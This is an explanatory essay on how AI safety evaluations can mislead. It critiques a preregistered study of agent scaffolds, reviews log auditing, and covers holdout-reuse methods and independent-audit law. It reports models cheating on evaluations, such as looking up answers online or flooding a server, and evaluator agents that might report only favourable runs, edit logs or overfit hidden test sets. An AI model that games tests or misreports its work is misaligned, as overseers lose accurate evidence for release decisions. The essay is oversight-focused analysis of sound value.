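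Both treatments of BBQ are defensible, but they measure different things. A model that says it can't tell who committed a theft, when the passage names the thief, is wrong without being prejudiced. A researcher could reasonably exclude such cases when measuring prejudice, but should include them when measuring whether the product still works. Under Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule, the two treatments would belong in separate grids. If they were combined in one grid, a company selling a critic scaffold could cite the 74.2% as evidence that its product makes models safer.

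Gringras had registered a test of all the results together, using between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffled datasets, but the October version reports only how many results in each curve are individually significant. Those counts also depend on how the analysis treats answers to the same question. His first plot treated these answers as independent, and correcting this made 13 more of the 54 results in the primary curve significant.

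The list of 29 choices also leaves out the format of the question and how the program finds the answer letter, both of which mattered a great deal. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering, and taking the last letter in its response instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% in one test. In a side experiment on commercial agent software, the program read the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as the answer "I". This produced a 48-point gap between two products. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. A specification curve could not have revealed the error, because every specification would have used the same faulty program.

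### Checking the study against its registration

The most basic departure from the registered plan was in the sycophancy test. The registered items asked models about themselves, for example whether they used self-attention (a standard component of language models). These questions test knowledge, not whether a model flatters the user. After data collection had begun, Gringras replaced them with opinion questions, registered the change in an addendum, and kept the old items as a control. A reviewer would have approved the replacement, but the paper mentions it only in the descriptions of the data and not in its table of nine deviations, so a reader who checked just the table would miss it.

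Gringras added Mistral before he could see which responses came from which scaffold. The average loss under map-reduce is about seven points with or without Mistral. But the addition affects the multi-agent result, because the five registered models show almost no average decline.

Gringras also changed the main statistical model. The registered one gave every question its own baseline, and he replaced it with a simpler regression that adjusts the standard errors for repeated questions. In February he wrote that the registered model had failed to converge and that the estimates were the same either way. In October he wrote that the records of those attempts were unavailable and that he couldn't make the comparison. An effect as large as that of map-reduce would almost certainly hold under either model. The small declines for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold might not, since they lose statistical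 significance when he leaves out either Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

A follow-up experiment lost more of its value as evidence. It tested whether telling a model to review its answer for bias makes it less accurate on BBQ, and accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Gringras had registered the follow-up separately, with a new set of questions. In February he described the sample as "fresh, non-overlapping", but all 600 questions came from the main study. He also didn't run the registered tests, and now calls the results descriptive. The models' responses were new, so the results are still informative, but they can't confirm that the pattern holds for other questions.

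One deviation repeated a problem that had prompted the study. Scaffolded models should have had 2,048 tokens per answer, but a configuration error limited them to 1,024. 42% of Gemini's logged answers to XSTest and OR-Bench reached the limit or came within 24 tokens of it, so the limit may have cut some of them short.

#### A tested model as the builder

Gringras built most of the software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he was testing. Leaving out its scores reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still large. But this check doesn't remove the effects of the model's design decisions. If Opus 4.6 wrote prompts or parsing rules that suit its own way of answering, they would still affect the other five models' scores. Gringras rates this risk as medium and recommends repeating the study with software that another model has built.

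Opus 4.6 also checked some of the scoring and agreed with the main judge on about 95% of the responses in the usable validation sample. Some of those responses were its own, although Gringras had written in February that no model scored its own responses. In February he also called a check of 30 open-ended answers an "expert manual audit". In the October version, he attributes what appears to be the same check to an AI agent running on Opus 4.6, with no independent human review. A reader of the first version would have thought that a person had ruled out lenient scoring.

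The February description of the scaffolds was also wrong. It gave ReAct no tools and let the critic allow two revisions, whereas in the October version ReAct has three tools and the critic allows one revision, as preregistered. Most models' sycophancy scores are identical in both versions, so Gringras evidently corrected the description without rerunning the experiment. Language models had helped substantially with the software, analysis and writing. A mismatch between a paper and the work behind it was also the usual failure in the papers that AI agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*.

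#### What registration and disclosure achieved

Registration helped most clearly with the scoring. An early draft used the keyword classifier, against the plan, and Gringras went back to the registered judge. The plan also fixed the two-point margin, so he couldn't widen it after seeing the results. It made failed predictions visible too. For instance, he had expected scaffolds to leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. "Pre-registration kept me from quietly rearranging any of this after the fact", he wrote in the post.

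It didn't prevent the wrong items, the wrong model behind Gemini's name, the token limit or the reused questions. Disclosure helped only later, when the corrected version let readers work out which results depended on these problems. The map-reduce decline on these benchmarks holds under every deviation, but the claim that the other two scaffolds slightly reduce safety does not. For eight months, readers couldn't tell from the label "preregistered" that this blinded study with public code contained several false statements about its own methods.

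### Risks the study did not test

All four benchmarks concern everyday faults: bias, sycophancy, false beliefs and misjudged refusals. Gringras did not test whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, partly because such tests could reveal new ways to attack. He also did not test for scheming. These risks matter most in decisions about releasing the strongest models.

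He argues in the post that if well-established benchmarks with clear answers can be this sensitive, there is no reason to assume that harder evaluations are not. He concedes that many harder evaluations already use open-ended tasks or scenarios, so the gap between formats may not apply to them. The choice of scorer probably still affects their results, since a test for scheming has no answer key. Tools and scaffolds may matter even more in these evaluations than on his benchmarks, given how much removing one tool lowered the rate of scheming in the experiment that Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed.

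## Checking the logs and separating who chooses from who is judged

Gringras found his 48-point parsing error by reading raw responses, and nobody could have found it from the published score. Selective reporting is just as hard to detect that way. If the evaluator agent in the 5% example reported a passing rate of 4.5%, its report would read the same whether it had run one specification or all eight. A reviewer looking for mistakes wouldn't find any, because each of the eight is defensible by itself. Reviewers passed most of the belief-driven immigration analyses for much the same reason. A reviewer can use an m-value to see that a result is unusual, but needs a record of the agent's work to see how the agent arrived at it.

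### How much the logs help

Luo and colleagues measured how much such a record helps. For each of the four faults they had looked for in AI research systems, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. An AI auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025) then judged whether each project had the fault, using either the finished paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
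|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting the flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the paper alone was almost no help. But 74% accuracy is still low for anyone who has to rely on it. Suppose one report in ten is faulty. Out of 100 reports, the auditor would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. About 3% of the reports it cleared would be faulty, compared with 10% before the audit. The audit is therefore useful for choosing which 35 reports a person should read, but it isn't accurate enough to decide which models to release.

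The auditor was worst at detecting when results had been chosen by test score, the fault most like an evaluator agent's selective reporting. It missed a third of those cases. If the auditor's errors were independent, an agent that could submit three such reports would have at least one go undetected 70% of the time.

Even these figures may overstate how well auditing would work in practice, because the auditor knew which fault to look for and the researchers had planted some of the faults by hand. The planted faults were mainly training on test data and misuse of metrics. Today's models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though.

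The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviews its own logs in a similar way to find target models that cheat. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating as solving a task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, even if no rule forbade it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three AI reviewers read each log alongside a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. CAISI counts cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed the successful cheating cases it published.

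In its logs, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up the answers to hacking challenges online three times, and an older model, o3, had done so once. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular software flaw but instead flooded it with random data. Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, but attempts were common, and all 14 models in one comparison had tried to guess an answer.

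Reviewers can introduce bias if they look for only one kind of error. Cheating makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. When METR's reviewers threw out GPT-5.4's illegitimate successes, their estimate of how long a task it could complete fell from about 13 hours to 6. Refusals and broken tools make a model look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes finding both in a search of 6,390 logs. A developer that corrected only for cheating would make its model look less dangerous than it is.

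### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer who has the agent's records can check for selection in five steps.

1. **Obtain every run, including the abandoned ones.** Runs that the agent classed as debugging belong in the record too, if they produced a score.
2. **Count the specifications the agent tried.** The reviewer can then demand stronger evidence. If the agent tried ten fresh sets of requests, dividing the usual 5% error rate by ten gives 0.5%. With 200 requests, the stricter rule from the earlier calculation then allows at most 2 harmful answers instead of 4.
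3. **Compare the first plan with the final one.** Each change needs a reason that would have held if the scores had been different. An AI monitor can do part of this, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.
4. **Rerun the reported specification on fresh requests.** This exposes a lucky draw, but only if the new set is large, since the 6% model passes a third of all tests with 200 requests.
5. **Rescore the stored answers with another judge.** A rerun with the same lenient judge will give the same lenient result.

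Rescoring with a different judge can change a result a lot. In the deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rated 50% of Grok 4.3's conversations as honest, while Grok 4.3 itself rated 97% as honest. Self-preference can't fully explain the gap, because Grok also rated 95% and 99% of the other two models' conversations as honest. A second judge shows how much the verdict depends on the judge, but people still have to read the disputed answers to decide which judge is right.

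### What makes a log trustworthy

An agent that can edit its own log can delete runs that it leaves out of its report. The safest arrangement is to send every request to the target model and the judge through a logging server that the agent can't change. The server should date each entry and attach a hash of the previous one, so that anyone can detect a later deletion. A reviewer can check for missing runs by comparing the tokens in the log with those billed for the target model.

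Shared logs can also reveal choices that nobody thought to report. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes one such case. CAISI had been running a software benchmark with internet access, and the benchmark's documentation didn't make clear whether to allow it. Its staff then learned from other evaluators' published logs that those evaluators ran the benchmark without access. CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can check the set-up while the rest stay hidden.

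Even a perfect log records only the work done on the logged system. An agent could try its specifications on another account or an earlier checkpoint, then make a single clean run on the official system. The log would also not reveal bias if an agent ran only one specification but made every choice in it to favour the result its principal hoped for. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect misuse that never appears in the logs. Preventing such misuse requires taking some of the choices away from the agent.

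### Dividing the roles

In the 5% example, an outside body could choose the requests, the judge and the threshold without seeing any of the target model's answers. The company's evaluator agent could then run the test, which requires access to the model but no discretion. Someone else could keep another set of requests hidden and use it once, on the final checkpoint.

With this division, the party that chooses can't use scores to guide its choices, and the agent sees the scores only after those choices are fixed. The hidden set protects against a different problem, a developer that has trained its model to do well on the known requests. An outside body that depends on the developer for its next contract may still defer to it by picking easy requests, even without seeing any scores.

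### How a hidden set wears out

A held-out test works only while nobody can learn from it, and every reported score reveals some information about the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly this information can add up in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels.

1. The entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each scores close to 50%.
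2. The entrant keeps the roughly 500 sets that scored above 50%, which agree with the hidden labels slightly more than chance.
3. For each label, the entrant submits the majority answer among those sets.

The final submission will score about 61% on the hidden labels and 50% on any others, because the entrant has learned only about the hidden labels. A developer's agent could similarly make small random changes to a safety filter, then keep and combine the ones that happened to lower the harmful rate on the hidden requests.

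#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method that limits what each answer reveals about hidden data. The developer can freely study one data set, while only the program that runs Thresholdout can see a second. For each version the developer submits, the program compares that version's average results on the two sets.

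- If the difference is smaller than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the open-set result. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
- If the difference is larger, the program returns the hidden-set result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is one percentage point. If a filter leaves 3.0% harmful answers on the open set and 3.4% on the hidden set, the developer gets the answer 3.0%. If it leaves 2% on the open set and 6% on the hidden set, the developer gets an answer near 6%, which shows that the filter has overfitted to the open set. Checking a version that hasn't overfitted uses almost none of the budget, so the developer can ask a very large number of questions if few versions overfit.

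Most safety tests have too few hidden requests for the proven guarantee to apply. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an error of two points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 345 million hidden requests. Using a fresh set for each question would take about one million in total. The method may work in practice with far fewer requests, because the formula covers the worst possible user and Dwork and colleagues note that tighter versions exist. But a safety evaluator with 630 requests couldn't cite the theorem.

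#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method is simpler. The program stores the best score so far and reports a new one only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds each new score it reports to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the best harmful rate is 6% and the margin is one point, the program reports 6% for a version that scores 5.4% and 5% for a version that scores 4.6%.

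This defeats the random-guess attack because the entrant can no longer see which guesses did slightly better than chance. Increasing submissions from 10 to 1,000 can multiply the error on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but it multiplies the Ladder's error bound by only about 1.4. The protection also does little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions under the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed.

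The basic version keeps a separate best score for each entrant and assumes that nobody enters twice. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. An evaluator agent can start a hundred copies of itself in a minute, so the holder should keep one record per target model, regardless of which agent asks.

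#### Answering only pass or fail

For a release decision, the holder can reveal even less by answering only "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues also analyse this kind of method, and they bound the risk by counting the possible sequences of answers. If the holder closes the set after the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail", so only one sequence of earlier answers is possible and the agent can't use it to learn about particular requests. The chance that an unsafe version passes is then at most the sum of the chances for each attempt. With 200 hidden requests and a limit of 2 harmful answers, a version with a true rate of 5% or more passes a single attempt at most 0.23% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance that an unsafe version passes is at most 2.3%.

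The drawback is that a developer whose model fails gets no help in fixing it. It would need an open set for that work.

### Drawing the checks at random

The holder can also draw the checks at random from a large pool after the developer has submitted the model. Someone other than the evaluator agent should make the draw, and only once, because an agent that can redraw can still pick the best of several sets.

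*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses how knowing the tests in advance affects developers. A developer that knows which tests will be run has no reason to improve at anything else. If it doesn't know, its best strategy is to improve at everything it thinks might be tested, which can include risks the evaluator hasn't thought of.

Drawing only a few tests from the pool gives a noisy score, but drawing many shows the developer more of the pool. In one model, a bound on the loss from the developer learning the tests rises with *s*/(*s* + *N*), where *s* is the number of tests the developer has seen and *N* is the number of tasks that matter. With 1,000 tasks and 50 more tests seen each round, the bound reaches a sixth of its maximum after four rounds and half after 20. The evaluator therefore has to keep adding new kinds of test.

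### Separate agents, same model

Giving each role to a different agent achieves little if all the agents run on the same model, because they may all make the same choice, as Gao and Xiao's 150 Claude agents did. If one Claude agent chose the checks and another reviewed the choice, the reviewer might not flag a choice it would also have made.

CAISI's use of three different reviewer models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 22% of faults, as Luo and colleagues' auditor did. A majority vote of three would miss 12% if their errors were independent, but still 22% if their errors were identical. The rate for models from different companies is probably in between, since they learn from much of the same text. An evaluator can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting those that all three reviewers miss.

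### What guidance and law require

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to state what claim a test supports and describe the tested system, the scaffold and the budget, including retries. It also asks how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and leaked answers. These disclosures would expose many of the choices evaluators make, but they don't include abandoned runs or the number of set-ups tried, so an evaluator could follow the playbook fully and still report only the most favourable of ten set-ups.

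The playbook also shows that outside testing doesn't always separate the roles. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. The testers chose the attack and found one that worked across those requests, so OpenAI's choice of requests didn't hide the weakness. If they had found nothing, readers would have had to ask whether an attack would have worked with other requests.

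From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job.

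The law doesn't specify who picks the safety checks. The developer chooses an auditor, who examines whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements. One requirement is to follow a safety framework that the developer writes, with its own thresholds. If the framework allows a lenient judge, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

Another clause forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could apply to selective reporting. A company that knowingly published one passing result and hid seven failures might violate it. But the clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and this exemption could protect a company whose agent made the selection without telling anyone.

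### Independence against access, time and cost

At the earlier prices, rerunning a specification on 2,000 fresh requests costs about $100, and rescoring stored answers costs less, so a developer would have trouble citing computing costs as a reason to refuse a review. Reading disputed answers takes far longer than rerunning or rescoring them. If expert trials are too slow to rerun, the reviewer can at least inspect the abandoned ones.

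Even well-funded outside evaluators can struggle to get the access they need. The Illinois law lets developers make auditors work on the premises and restrict their notes, for reasons such as trade secrets and security. When an outsider tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer can also see every hidden request. Whoever holds the hidden test set should therefore treat it as used after one test, unless the developer can't read the traffic. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, access to models' reasoning, which can reveal whether a model recognised a test. Such access depends on the developer's goodwill, and evaluators who want to keep it may hesitate to publish harsh results.

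An independent evaluator with too little money can also produce a falsely reassuring result. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An outsider who could afford only 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model's hacking ability. For tests like this, it may be better to have the developer run a plan that outsiders wrote, on a system that outsiders log, than to have outsiders run a weaker test themselves.
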